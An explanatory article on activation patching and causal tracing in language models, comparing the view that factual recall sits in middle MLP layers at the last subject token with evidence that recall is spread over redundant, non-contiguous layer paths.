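# How intervention scale and layer choice affect activation patching of factual recall

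## How activation patching tests where a model recalls a fact

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two slightly different inputs, copies some of the internal values (the activations) from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. If the copied values restore an answer that the second run had lost, they carried information the answer depends on. Researchers also call the method causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis, sometimes meaning the general technique and sometimes one variant of it.

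Much of this work concerns factual recall in language models. A model that completes a sentence about a landmark with the right city must connect the name with the city somewhere, and researchers want to know at which layer and at which word. An older approach trains a small classifier to predict a property from the model's internal vectors. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a successful classifier only establishes a correlation, since the vectors may contain a property that the model never uses. Patching changes the vectors themselves, so it measures their causal effect on the output.

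### From the prompt to the answer

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model should continue with "Seattle". *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses this prompt as an illustration and reports that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. GPT-J first divides the prompt into nine tokens, which are words or pieces of words, splitting "Needle" into "Need" and "le". The piece "le" is the last subject token, the final token of the entity's name. Many experiments focus on this token because it is the first position at which the model has the whole name to work with.

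For each token the model looks up a vector, the embedding. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own and is simply the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Write h_i(l) for the residual stream at token i after layer l. If a_i(l) is the output of the layer's attention part and m_i(l) the output of its MLP part, usually called the MLP layer, the update is

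h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

Attention computes its output from the vectors of token i and of all the tokens before it, and it is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the result and multiplies by a second matrix. (In most GPT models the MLP layer takes in what attention has just added; GPT-J computes the two side by side.)

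After the last layer the model takes the vector at the final token, here "of", and converts it into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits. Writing z(x) for the logit of token x, the model's probability for x is

P(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(v)), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

The model predicts the city at "of", but the embedding of "of" holds nothing about any landmark, so information about the Space Needle has to reach that position through attention. The model could look up the city while processing "le" and then move the answer to "of". It could also move only the landmark's identity and look up the city at "of", or split the work between the two positions and over many layers. All of these would produce the same word, so the output alone can't show which one happened.

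### The three runs

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a version of the experiment with three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as it stands and the researcher saves the activations at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher damages the subject before the first layer. Causal tracing does this by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and to no others, so the words that state the relation ("is in the city of") stay intact. The usual noise strength is three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, which for GPT-J comes to 0.094. The model then runs as normal on the damaged input. In the Space Needle example the probability of "Seattle" drops from 0.923 to 0.001.
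3. In the patched run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run, noise included, up to some chosen point, for instance layer 10 at the token "le". There the saved clean vector replaces the corrupted one. The remaining layers compute their outputs from this mixture, in which one position is clean and the others still carry the damage.

Each patched run tests one token at one layer, so to map the whole model, the researcher repeats it for every combination of token and layer. For a nine-token prompt in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, that takes 252 patched runs. The scores form a grid, and studies of recall average such grids over hundreds of facts.

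How to read the grid depends on which activation is patched. The residual stream after layer 10 contains the contributions of all ten layers up to that point, so if restoring it brings back the answer, layer 10 itself may not be responsible. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component patched late in the model has already taken in clean versions of everything before it. Restoring only the MLP output m_i(10) is a narrower test, because it puts back what one layer added and leaves the rest of the sum corrupted. Even that output, though, was computed from a clean input.

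### Total effect, indirect effect and recovered fraction

The terms for scoring these runs come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that Vig and colleagues brought to language models. In their example, a drug acts on a disease but also gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also acts on the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, and the analysis measures how much of the drug's overall effect passes through it. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug, and a neuron, a layer or a single vector corresponds to the aspirin.

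Let S be any score for the correct answer. Then

total effect = S(clean) − S(corrupted)

indirect effect = S(patched) − S(corrupted)

recovered fraction = indirect effect / total effect

For the Space Needle in GPT-J, with probability as the score, the total effect is 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922. A recovered fraction of 0 means the patch left the score unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the score. The fraction can fall outside that range, for example when a patch pushes the score below its corrupted level. The fractions for different places don't have to add up to 1, since two patches may each restore the same information.

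If the noise hardly lowers the score, the total effect in the denominator is close to zero and the fraction becomes unstable, so experimenters select their facts first. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, kept only facts with one-token answers and a sufficient gap between the clean and corrupted runs. To collect 256 facts, they had to go through 390 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and 581 for Mixtral-8x7B. Results of this kind therefore describe facts that the model knows firmly and whose recall noise can disrupt.

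Two scores are in common use. One is the probability of the correct answer, P(r). The other is the logit difference between the correct answer r and a chosen wrong answer r′:

LD(r, r′) = z(r) − z(r′)

When experimenters corrupt a prompt by replacing one name with another, the new name determines the wrong answer. For example, replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" makes "Rome" the wrong answer to compare with "Paris". If they add noise instead, they have to choose a wrong answer themselves.

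The two scores can differ greatly for the same patch. Suppose, for illustration, that all tokens except "Seattle" and "Portland" have logits low enough to ignore. The probability of "Seattle" is then 1 / (1 + exp(−LD)).

| Run (invented numbers) | Logit of "Seattle" | Logit of "Portland" | Logit difference | Probability of "Seattle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 10 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Corrupted | 5 | 13 | −8 | 0.0003 |
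| Patched | 9 | 12 | −3 | 0.047 |

Measured in probability, the total effect is 0.982 − 0.0003, or about 0.982, and the indirect effect is 0.047 − 0.0003, or about 0.047. The recovered fraction is just under 5%, so a researcher looking at a grid of such values would probably pass over this place. Measured in logit difference, the total effect is 4 − (−8) = 12 and the indirect effect is −3 − (−8) = 5. The recovered fraction is then about 42%, which makes the same place look like a major contributor.

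The gap comes from the exponential in the formula for P. Suppose a second patch adds another 5 to the logit difference, taking it from −3 to 2. The probability rises from 0.047 to 0.881. Both patches change the logit difference by the same amount, but the second raises the probability by 83 percentage points and the first by only 5, because the second is applied when the two cities have nearly equal logits. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. They trust the logit difference most because the layers' outputs add up in the residual stream and the logits are a nearly linear function of that sum.

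Logit difference also has a weakness, because a patch that only lowers the wrong answer's logit still counts as a recovery. Looking at the two logits separately helps. In the table, 4 of the 5 units gained come from a higher logit for "Seattle" and 1 from a lower logit for "Portland". Lu and colleagues separated the two logits for one component of Qwen3. Restoring it raised the logit difference by 0.463 on average, of which 0.394 came from a higher logit for the correct answer. The correct answer never became the model's top prediction, however, so counting only right answers would have shown no effect.

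### The choices every experiment must make

The procedure so far leaves a good deal open. Besides the score, the experimenter has to settle these points:

1. How to corrupt the subject, and how strongly. Noise comes with a strength. The alternatives are to replace the subject by a different name, or to overwrite it with a neutral value such as an average over many prompts.
2. Which activation to inject, and at what scale. It can be the residual stream, the output of an MLP or attention layer, or something as small as one neuron. Ordinary patching inserts the saved activation unchanged, at an injected scale of 1, but nothing prevents an experimenter from multiplying it by 0.5 or 3 first. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, use a related control, a coefficient α that moves an activation part of the way from its present value (α =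 0) to its value in the other run (α = 1), or beyond it.
3. Which token and which layers receive it. Experimenters often restore a window, a block of neighbouring layers, in place of a single layer. A window of three centred on layer 10 covers layers 9, 10 and 11. Hase and colleagues used windows of five by default and ten for the Space Needle illustration.
4. Whether the layers after the patch recompute their outputs or stay fixed.

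After a patch, the model recomputes the later layers by default, which is easy to overlook. Suppose restoring the clean vector at "le" after layer 5 makes the model predict "Seattle" again. Layers 6 and up then also had a clean vector to work with at that position, and any of them may have looked up the city. The result shows that the layer 5 vector was enough to recover the answer, but not whether it already contained the city.

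Locking prevents later layers from processing the entity's positions any further. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, take the entity's vectors after some layer of an otherwise normal run and copy them into all later layers. They then search for the earliest layer at which the model still answers correctly. If the answer is still correct after locking at layer 5, the model doesn't need later layers to process the entity's positions, though it may still need them to process other positions. Meng and colleagues blocked only part of the later processing, holding the later MLP outputs at the patched token to their corrupted values while attention continued to recompute. An early layer can therefore look important when later layers recompute and unimportant when they don't, without the two findings contradicting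 each other.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the corruption, the score and the window, and found that each could change which components appeared to matter.

If activation patching identifies the wrong components, anyone inspecting a model for false, biased or private information will look in places that do not hold it. The consequences may be worse for someone editing the model, since changing the wrong weights can disturb unrelated facts and leave the target fact unchanged.

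Researchers interpret these experiments in three ways. Meng and colleagues concluded that recall is localized in the model's middle MLP layers as it processes the last subject token. Hochman and colleagues argue that recall is spread out and redundant, since a fact needs several layers, often with gaps between them, and another set of layers would usually work as well. A third view is that the result depends on what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring clean activations in a corrupted run tests which activations are sufficient to recover the answer, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests which are necessary for it, and the two tests can identify different parts of the same model.

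## The case that facts are recalled at a definite site

The view that recall has a definite site goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the paper that introduced causal tracing. In one example, GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, continues a sentence about Shaquille O'Neal's sport with "basketball". Meng and colleagues could change the answer to "soccer" by copying in a single vector from a run on the same sentence about the soccer player Megan Rapinoe. Vectors from two places had a strong effect of this kind. The early site is at the last token of the name, in lower and middle layers, and the late site is at the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers.

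The effect at the late site is expected because the last token's vector near the top of the model is a nearly finished answer. There is no similar reason to expect an effect at the name, which comes several words before the model has to answer.

Meng and colleagues interpret the early site as the place where the model retrieves the fact. On their account, each MLP layer in the middle of the model receives a vector that identifies the subject and outputs a vector that carries properties of the subject memorized during training. These outputs add up in the residual stream. Attention in higher layers then copies the sum to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. They therefore hypothesize that recall happens in MLP layers rather than attention, in the middle of the model, and at the last subject token.

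### The traces in GPT-2 XL

To find facts that GPT-2 XL could recall, Meng and colleagues took prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements they had built, and had the model continue each one with the most probable token at each step. If the correct answer appeared before any other capitalized word, they cut the text just before the answer and used the result as a prompt. They sampled 1,000 of these prompts, for which the model gave the correct answer a mean probability of 27.0%.

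They then added noise at three standard deviations to the subject's embeddings, using ten noise samples per prompt. This lowered the mean probability to 8.47%, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Next they restored clean activations one place at a time. They restored a single layer for whole residual-stream vectors but a window of ten layers for MLP and attention outputs, because restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect. The largest average gains, with layers numbered from 0, were as follows.

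| Clean activations restored | Token | Gain in probability (points) | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs, centred on layer 17 | Last subject token | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs, centred on layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 | 43% |

Each fraction divides an average gain by the average total effect of 18.6. The first row uses the 8.7-point gain from the paper's main text. The appendix instead gives a restored probability of 15.0%, which would make the gain only 6.5 points, or 35% of the total effect. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the MLP window, where it matches the main text, so a copying error is possible.

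Restoring one vector at the last subject token thus recovers almost half of what the noise destroyed. This is a striking concentration, since a nine-token prompt passes through 432 such vectors in GPT-2 XL. It supports the claim about the token more than the claim about the layer, because earlier layers also contributed to the vector. The second and third rows show that, at the last subject token, a window of MLP outputs recovers four times as much as a window of attention outputs. Attention has its large effect at the end of the prompt, about fifteen layers higher, as expected if attention retrieves a result that the MLP layers have already produced.

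Patching has a larger average effect when the layer is chosen separately for each fact. When Meng and colleagues used the most effective layer for each fact, patching one vector at the last subject token raised the probability to 19.5% on average, a recovered fraction of 59%. Patching the best MLP window for each fact, at any token, raised it to 23.6%, or 81%. Part of the increase comes from choosing the highest of many values, but the gap also suggests that the peak falls at different layers for different facts, so averaging over 1,000 facts blurs it.

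The choice of token needs a check of its own. The last subject token is also the last token that receives noise, and an effect there might mark the edge of the damage and have nothing to do with the name. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the traces with noise on the following token as well. The effects became somewhat smaller, since the model now had trouble reading the relation too, but they remained concentrated at the last subject token. (The study also tried other noise distributions, which gave smaller but measurable effects.)

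The hypothesis does not fit every fact. When GPT-2 XL is asked who developed NTFS, a file system whose name is split into tokens almost letter by letter, its answer depends on the MLP outputs at the final letter, as the hypothesis predicts. For "Windows Media Player", however, the decisive token is "Windows", and for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" it is "Mitsubishi". In both names the first word is enough to identify the company. These cases fit a slightly looser version of the claim, in which the lookup happens once the model has processed enough of the name to identify what it refers to. Other cases fit neither version. In one low-confidence example about a musician's instrument, no MLP window inside the name mattered much, and the model seemed to predict "piano" from the word "performing" in the prompt.

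### Cutting the MLP layers out of the path

The plain trace leaves open whether a clean vector at the end of "Space Needle" already holds the city or only identifies the landmark. To separate the two possibilities, Meng and colleagues severed part of the model's computation, in these steps:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the output of every MLP layer at the last subject token.
2. Run it again and insert the clean vector at that token after layer l.
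3. Let the model continue, but at that token replace each later MLP output with the corrupted one from step 1. Attention recomputes as usual.
4. Compare the probability of the correct answer with the result of the same patch without the replacement.
5. Repeat this for every layer l, then do the whole series again with the attention outputs frozen in place of the MLP outputs.

The residual stream is a sum, so the vector at the last subject token after some higher layer L is

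h(L) = h(l) + [a(l+1) + … + a(L)] + [m(l+1) + … + m(L)]

In the severed run, h(l) is clean and the model recomputes the attention terms, while every m term keeps its corrupted value. The model should still give the correct answer if h(l) already contains the city. If h(l) only identifies the landmark, the model should fail, because the MLP layers that would have turned the landmark into a city can no longer respond to it.

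Clean vectors from the lowest layers lost most of their effect when the later MLP outputs were frozen at their corrupted values, while vectors from higher layers kept theirs. Meng and colleagues put this change at about layer 18 in GPT-2 XL, close to the centre of the most effective MLP window. They found no similar loss when they froze the attention outputs at the same token.

The severed runs are stronger evidence for a lookup than any number in the table. A large effect at layer 15 could mean that the vector there is a convenient place to reinsert the subject's identity. The severed runs also show that the effect of restoring a vector depends on later MLP processing below the middle layers, but not above them. The middle MLP layers therefore add something to the residual stream that the answer requires.

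However, the model computed the frozen MLP outputs from a damaged name, so they may push the prediction towards a wrong answer. Part of the loss would then come from interference rather than a missing lookup. The attention runs count against this explanation, because frozen attention outputs are corrupted too and did little harm. They don't rule it out, since the corrupted MLP outputs could be larger or more misleading.

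An experiment in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* supports the same conclusion without using corrupted activations. It zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive layers at the last subject token, first for MLP layers and then for attention.

This 2023 study then decoded the subject's vector into vocabulary words and counted how many were attributes of the subject. Removing the early MLP outputs reduced the share of attributes by about 88%, while removing the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This share measures what the vector contains rather than whether the model answers correctly, so it complements the severed runs. The study also found subject attributes spread across the early and middle MLP layers.

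### The same pattern in other models

Meng and colleagues repeated the traces on GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and again found MLP effects at the last subject token and attention effects at the end of the prompt. But in GPT-J, restoring attention outputs in the first few layers at the last subject token also had a strong effect. This seems to conflict with the claim that attention plays little part in the lookup.

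In a follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) took up the discrepancy and presented MEMIT, a method for writing thousands of facts into a model at once. They began by tracing 501 facts that GPT-J predicts correctly, again using noise of three standard deviations, ten draws and ten-layer windows, and then ran the severed version. Freezing attention at the last subject token did not change the curve of effects across layers. Freezing the MLP outputs produced a large gap from the original curve, which shrank after layer 8. From this they selected layers 3 to 8 as the ones that matter for recall.

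They suggest that the early attention effect comes from the model assembling the pieces of a name into one unit. GPT-J has far fewer layers than GPT-2 XL, so it may have to do this within a layer or two. If so, attention assembles the name and the MLP layers supply the fact, and a plain trace shows effects from both because the model needs both to answer. The severed runs are consistent with this, but they don't show directly that the early attention layers assemble names.

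Results from Mamba, a model with a different design, also support the choice of token. Mamba has neither attention nor separate MLP layers. It consists of identical blocks, each with one path that brings in information from earlier tokens and another that controls how much of it passes. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced 400 facts in a version with 2.8 billion parameters, replacing the subject with another name instead of adding noise. They too found an early site at the last subject token and a late site at the end of the prompt. The vector at the last subject token had a strong effect up to layer 46. After that layer its effect dropped abruptly to almost none, while the vector at the end of the prompt restored the answer completely. But unlike in GPT models, where MLP layers are active mainly at the early site, no component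 of the Mamba block was. Severing the paths one by one showed that each mattered there, so Mamba offers no clear counterpart to the claim about MLP layers.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) re-examined the original result. Its average traces reproduced the separation between early MLP and late attention effects, but many traces of single facts didn't show it, and in some the MLP layers mattered at both sites. The paper also traced two kinds of grammatical agreement. The separation disappeared for agreement between a determiner and its noun. It was fainter for agreement between subject and verb, where the MLP layers had their strongest effect at layers 30 to 35, above the attention peak near layer 25. The variation between single-fact traces weakens any claim about how a particular fact is recalled. The grammar results support the hypothesis in one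 way, because they show that causal tracing doesn't produce an early MLP site for every task.

The pattern mostly holds in more recent models, with at least one exception. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both sites in four models, some of which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. But Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that Qwen-based models rely more on early attention than on MLP layers. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the account based on those two sites the "canonical picture", and lists later refinements such as the finding that several mechanisms add their contributions to the same answer.

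### A range of layers

Meng and colleagues conjectured that a model could store any fact equally well in any one of its middle MLP layers, and that the order of the layers within that range has no special importance. Their hypothesis therefore doesn't tie each fact to one particular layer, such as layer 15 or 17.

Their reason came from work on BERT, an older model that reads a sentence in both directions. Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021), in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, found that the model tends towards commutativity, meaning that swapping layers changes its behaviour little. They attributed this mainly to the connections that add each layer's input to its output, which form the residual stream. The argument extends fairly naturally to recall. If several MLP layers can all read the subject from the residual stream, and attention later reads only the sum of what they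 add, it makes no difference which of them adds "Seattle".

The conjecture can hold only for layers after the model has assembled the name and before attention has copied the result away, because earlier layers have no complete name to look up and later ones add the answer too late. Even for the layers in between, the evidence from BERT is suggestive at best, and Zhao and colleagues also saw some hierarchy among the layers. A causal trace of existing facts can't establish where a model could have stored them, so Meng and colleagues tested the idea by editing the weights of a single layer.

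In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues treat layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J as working jointly, each adding a portion of the fact to the residual stream, so their method spreads a new fact over all six. This fits the early observation that restoring a single MLP output does almost nothing while restoring ten does a lot. The term "middle" is used loosely for these layers, since layers 3 to 8 lie between about a tenth and three tenths of the way up GPT-J, and layer 17 lies about a third of the way up GPT-2 XL.

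The hypothesis is therefore consistent with a fact drawing on several neighbouring MLP layers, or with one of those layers substituting for another. Evidence against it would have to show that recall regularly needs layers well outside the range, that it happens at other tokens, or that attention itself performs the lookup.

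## The case that recall is spread over many layers and has several routes

Causal tracing starts with a damaged run and measures how much of the answer a clean vector restores. Hochman and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) instead started with facts that a model already recalls and removed as much of its processing of the entity as they could without losing the answer. The remaining layers are enough for the model to recall the fact from the entity's name.

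The experiments used LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), with 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each model that it completes correctly with a single token. An attribute-computation path is a set of layers that suffices to produce the answer. A path is minimal if removing any one of its layers loses the answer. One fact can have several minimal paths of different lengths.

### Locking and isolating

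The worked example is the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German". Write h_e(l) for the residual stream at the tokens of the entity's name after layer l. Locking at layer ℓ sets

h_e(k) = h_e(ℓ) for every later layer k > ℓ

so the name gets no further processing. Attention at "is" can still read the entity at every layer, but above layer ℓ it always finds the same vectors there. If the lock comes too early, the model continues with something generic such as "The". In the example, layer 9 is the first at which the locked model still answers "German". This is the earliest sufficient layer for the prompt.

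*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) used an older form of the operation, called freezing, on every token before the current one, including the words of the question. On 194 questions about capital cities, three 32-layer models did about as well as normal when these tokens were frozen after roughly 15 layers. That is much later than the averages for LLaMA and Qwen below, but a model frozen in this way also has to finish processing the question by then.

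Locking shows where a path can end. To find out which of the earlier layers it needs, Hochman and colleagues used a second operation, isolating. It requires another prompt with an entity of the same type and the same number of tokens but a different answer, here "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English". Isolating layers 4 and 8 then works as follows:

- Layer 4 receives Merkel's embedding directly.
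- Layer 8 receives the output of layer 4.
- At the skipped layers, the entity's position holds the activations from the Gates run.
- After layer 8 the model runs normally.

The skipped layers are filled with Gates activations because attention at "is" can read from the entity's position at any layer. If the skipped layers held Merkel's ordinary states, the answer might come from a layer that is supposed to be out of use. With the Gates activations there, any information that leaks from those layers points to "English", so if the model still outputs "German", the skipped layers were not the source.

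### The greedy search

A model with 32 layers has more than four billion subsets of layers, far too many to test for each prompt. Hochman and colleagues therefore built each path one jump at a time:

1. Run the original prompt and note the answer. Run the prompt with the other entity and save the activations at the entity's position in every layer.
2. Lock the original entity at each layer in turn, starting from the embedding, until the model gives the right answer. This layer is the limit. If the embedding alone is enough, the path is empty and the search ends.
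3. Start a path that contains only the embedding.
4. From the last layer in the path, find the farthest layer up to the limit to which the entity's state can jump. A jump counts as valid if the model answers correctly with the other entity's activations in the skipped layers, both when the later layers run normally and when the state is locked at the limit.
5. Add the new layer to the path. Stop if it is the limit, or if locking its output already gives the right answer. Otherwise return to step 4.

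In the Merkel example, the limit is layer 9. A jump from the embedding to layer 4 works, but a jump from the embedding to layer 5 fails because the model outputs "English". The farthest valid jump from layer 4 is to layer 8.

This procedure gives what they call the primary path. To look for an alternative, they reran the search with the model's final layer as the limit and dropped the check that locks the state at the old limit, so the new path could end anywhere.

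### What the search found

| Average | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the path | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Skip size, in layers | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

On average, LLaMA has to process the entity only up to layer 4.61 and Qwen up to layer 7.97, although for some prompts the limit is layer 15 or 20. Nearly all paths contain more than one layer, so a fact doesn't usually come from a single layer. The search skipped at least one layer in 33.1% of LLaMA's primary paths and 78.6% of Qwen's. It also found an alternative to the primary path in 80.1% of cases for LLaMA and 82.7% for Qwen, usually one that ended much deeper in the model.

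The evidence for gaps is much stronger in Qwen than in LLaMA. The average primary path in LLaMA ends at layer 4.61. With layers numbered from 0, such a path could include 5.61 layers and the embedding, or 6.61 steps. Subtracting the skip size of 0.7 gives the reported length of 5.91, so the skip size evidently counts all the layers a path leaves out. The average primary path in LLaMA therefore uses about 4.9 of the 5.6 available layers, and two thirds of these paths skip none. In Qwen, the average primary path uses about 7 of 9 available layers.

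Part of the contrast between primary and alternative paths comes from the search, which always takes the farthest jump that works. Removing the limit will therefore tend to send it deeper. The limit also caps the length of the primary path, which can't contain more layers than lie below its end. Hochman and colleagues describe the primary path as the most compact route to the fact, but a search that took short jumps where possible might have found other compact routes.

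A further experiment shows that the layers are partly interchangeable. Hochman and colleagues joined the first steps of a primary path to the last steps of the alternative path for the same prompt. At least one such hybrid gave the right answer for 35.4% of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen, but none worked for the remaining two thirds or so. Prompts with a working hybrid had an average of 2.75 in LLaMA and 4.13 in Qwen. Several layers in one original path can replace a single layer in the other.

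They also found that broad facts, such as which continent a place is on, sometimes needed fewer layers than specific ones, such as where a company has its headquarters. The ranking of fact types changed between the models and between primary and alternative paths, so this result is only suggestive.

### Whether the finished state is enough

If recall amounts to building up the right state at the entity's position, the state at the end of a path should be all the model needs. Four further tests, here described with the Merkel and Gates prompts, checked this by changing what the entity's position holds at different layers:

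- Representation knockout lets the path run to its end, then puts Gates's activations in all higher layers. It tests whether the model still needs the entity's state after the path is complete.
- Downstream injection puts Merkel's finished state in all layers above the end of the path and Gates's activations in all layers below, including those on the path. It tests whether the finished state works without its history.
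- Path plus continuation puts the finished state in the path's own layers too, so that only the skipped layers hold Gates's activations.
- Global broadcast puts the finished state in every layer and leaves no trace of Gates.

The table gives the share of prompts for which the model no longer produced the right answer.

| Paths tested | Representation knockout | Downstream injection | Path plus continuation | Global broadcast |
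|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, primary | 99.50% | 44.50% | 34.45% | 37.00% |
| LLaMA, alternative | 94.95% | 76.60% | 48.25% | 61.95% |
| Qwen, primary | 99.40% | 56.05% | 53.20% | 62.65% |
| Qwen, alternative | 94.35% | 76.85% | 64.55% | 78.65% |

The knockout figures are unsurprising, because in all its higher layers the model reads from an entity with a different answer. But they confirm that the information has not yet moved to "is" when the path ends.

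Downstream injection is more informative. Its failure rate is 44.5% for LLaMA's primary paths, although locking at the same layer succeeds by definition. Both methods put the same state in all the higher layers, but in the lower layers a plain lock leaves Merkel's ordinary states in place, while downstream injection replaces them with Gates's. The model also processes "is" through those lower layers, where it attends to the entity's states. In nearly half the cases, those lower-layer states determine whether the model reaches the right answer.

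This could happen because the computation at "is" depends on Merkel's intermediate states, or because Gates's activations interfere with recall. The other two tests help distinguish these explanations. Removing Gates from the path's own layers lowers the failure rate by 10 points in LLaMA but only 3 in Qwen. When Gates is removed from every layer, the model still fails on 37% of prompts in LLaMA and 63% in Qwen, so interference from Gates can't be the whole explanation. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the model uses the intermediate states themselves, and that a path often works as a unit. But early layers may also be unable to use a state that normally appears only in later layers. Qwen's results suggest this, since it fails more often with Merkel's finished state in its early layers (62.65%) than with Gates's ordinary early states there (56.05%).

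They also tested the intermediate states more directly. For each layer on a path, they replaced the layer's input at the entity's position with Gates's, but restored its output there to its value from the clean path. This left the entity's own processing undisturbed but prevented later tokens from reading Merkel's representation at that layer. If the answer changed, it had depended on a later token reading that representation. At least one such layer appeared in 50.1% of LLaMA's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen's, and in more than 80% of the alternative paths in both models. Paths with such a layer were longer. Among LLaMA's primary paths, their average length was 7.4, compared with 4.4 for the rest.

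About 15% of all paths required such a reading at layer 0. Hochman and colleagues had not expected this, since the model should not have computed the fact by then. The input to layer 0 is only the embedding of the name, so in these cases the token "is" must receive part of the name rather than a retrieved fact.

That also qualifies what the earliest sufficient layer means. Locking affects only the entity's positions, so a state that merely identifies Merkel would pass the test if the model can find her language later, while it processes "is". Hochman and colleagues looked for explicit identification by inserting states into an unrelated prompt and checking whether the model wrote out the entity's full name. This worked somewhere along the path for only 12.9% of LLaMA's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. These low rates suggest that recall doesn't depend on a state that spells out the name,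 but this method can easily miss an identity in some other form.

### What the skipped layers receive

Isolating fills the skipped layers with another entity's activations, which could change the path that the search is meant to find. Hochman and colleagues therefore repeated the search, this time filling the skipped layers with the state from the preceding layer on the path. Attention at "is" then reads a representation of Merkel at every layer.

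Path lengths hardly changed. The average primary path went from 5.91 to 5.88 in LLaMA and from 7.97 to 7.92 in Qwen, while the average alternative path went from 9.47 to 8.99 in LLaMA and from 10.47 to 10.69 in Qwen. The depth at which primary paths ended also barely moved, from layer 4.61 to 4.65 in LLaMA and from 7.97 to 8.02 in Qwen, but this is weak evidence because locking sets their limit before the search begins.

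The alternative paths ended later, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in LLaMA and 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. Much of the shift came from layers near the top. In LLaMA, layers 27 to 30 each appeared in 9–15% of alternative paths, up from 1–3%. In Qwen, the second-to-last layer appeared in 22%. Hochman and colleagues suggest that Gates's activations force the model to compute the fact early enough to override them. Without that constraint, a search that favours long jumps can delay the computation.

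The topmost layers may contribute to the answer without retrieving the fact. The search stops as soon as locking gives the right answer, so if a path continues to layer 28, the locked state must have given a wrong answer before that layer corrected it. But Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that replacing "Italy" with "France" in the top third of their models had no effect on which capital the models named. If LLaMA also attends little to the entity in its top layers, layer 28 is unlikely to be where it retrieves the fact. The layer may only move a correct token that was already close to the top into first place, since the search checks only whether the correct token ranks first.

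Hochman and colleagues conclude that the amount of computation is a property of the task, while its depth depends on the noise. The evidence is solid for depth but weaker for amount, because two sets of paths can have the same average length but consist of different layers. In any case, neither layer 14 nor layer 18 can be treated as the location of LLaMA's second route.

### Paths that the search misses or gets wrong

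Hochman and colleagues' search never undoes a jump, so it can miss valid paths, and they used only two limits per prompt. They therefore regard the redundancy they found as a lower bound. This is fair for the number of working paths, but because the search is greedy, the paths it found may not be minimal.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, study searches that start from a whole network and remove parts one by one. They prove that if adding parts to a working set never breaks it, the final set contains no part or group of parts that could still be removed. The same condition matters when a search jumps over layers. Suppose it has jumped from layer 4 to layer 8 because every longer jump failed with all the remaining layers running. If adding layers never breaks a working path, the longer jumps would also fail with fewer layers, so layer 8 is indispensable.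 Otherwise, a path without layer 8 might work once some later layer is also removed.

A toy network in the same paper illustrates the problem. It takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and should output x₂. One part passes on x₂, two parts each pass on x₁, and the network combines them by exclusive or, so the two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing either copy makes the output wrong, so all three parts look necessary, but removing both copies leaves the output correct. Another part computes the exclusive or of x₁ and x₂, which gives x₂ by a second route when combined with one copy of x₁. The first route has one part and the second has two, but neither contains an unnecessary part.

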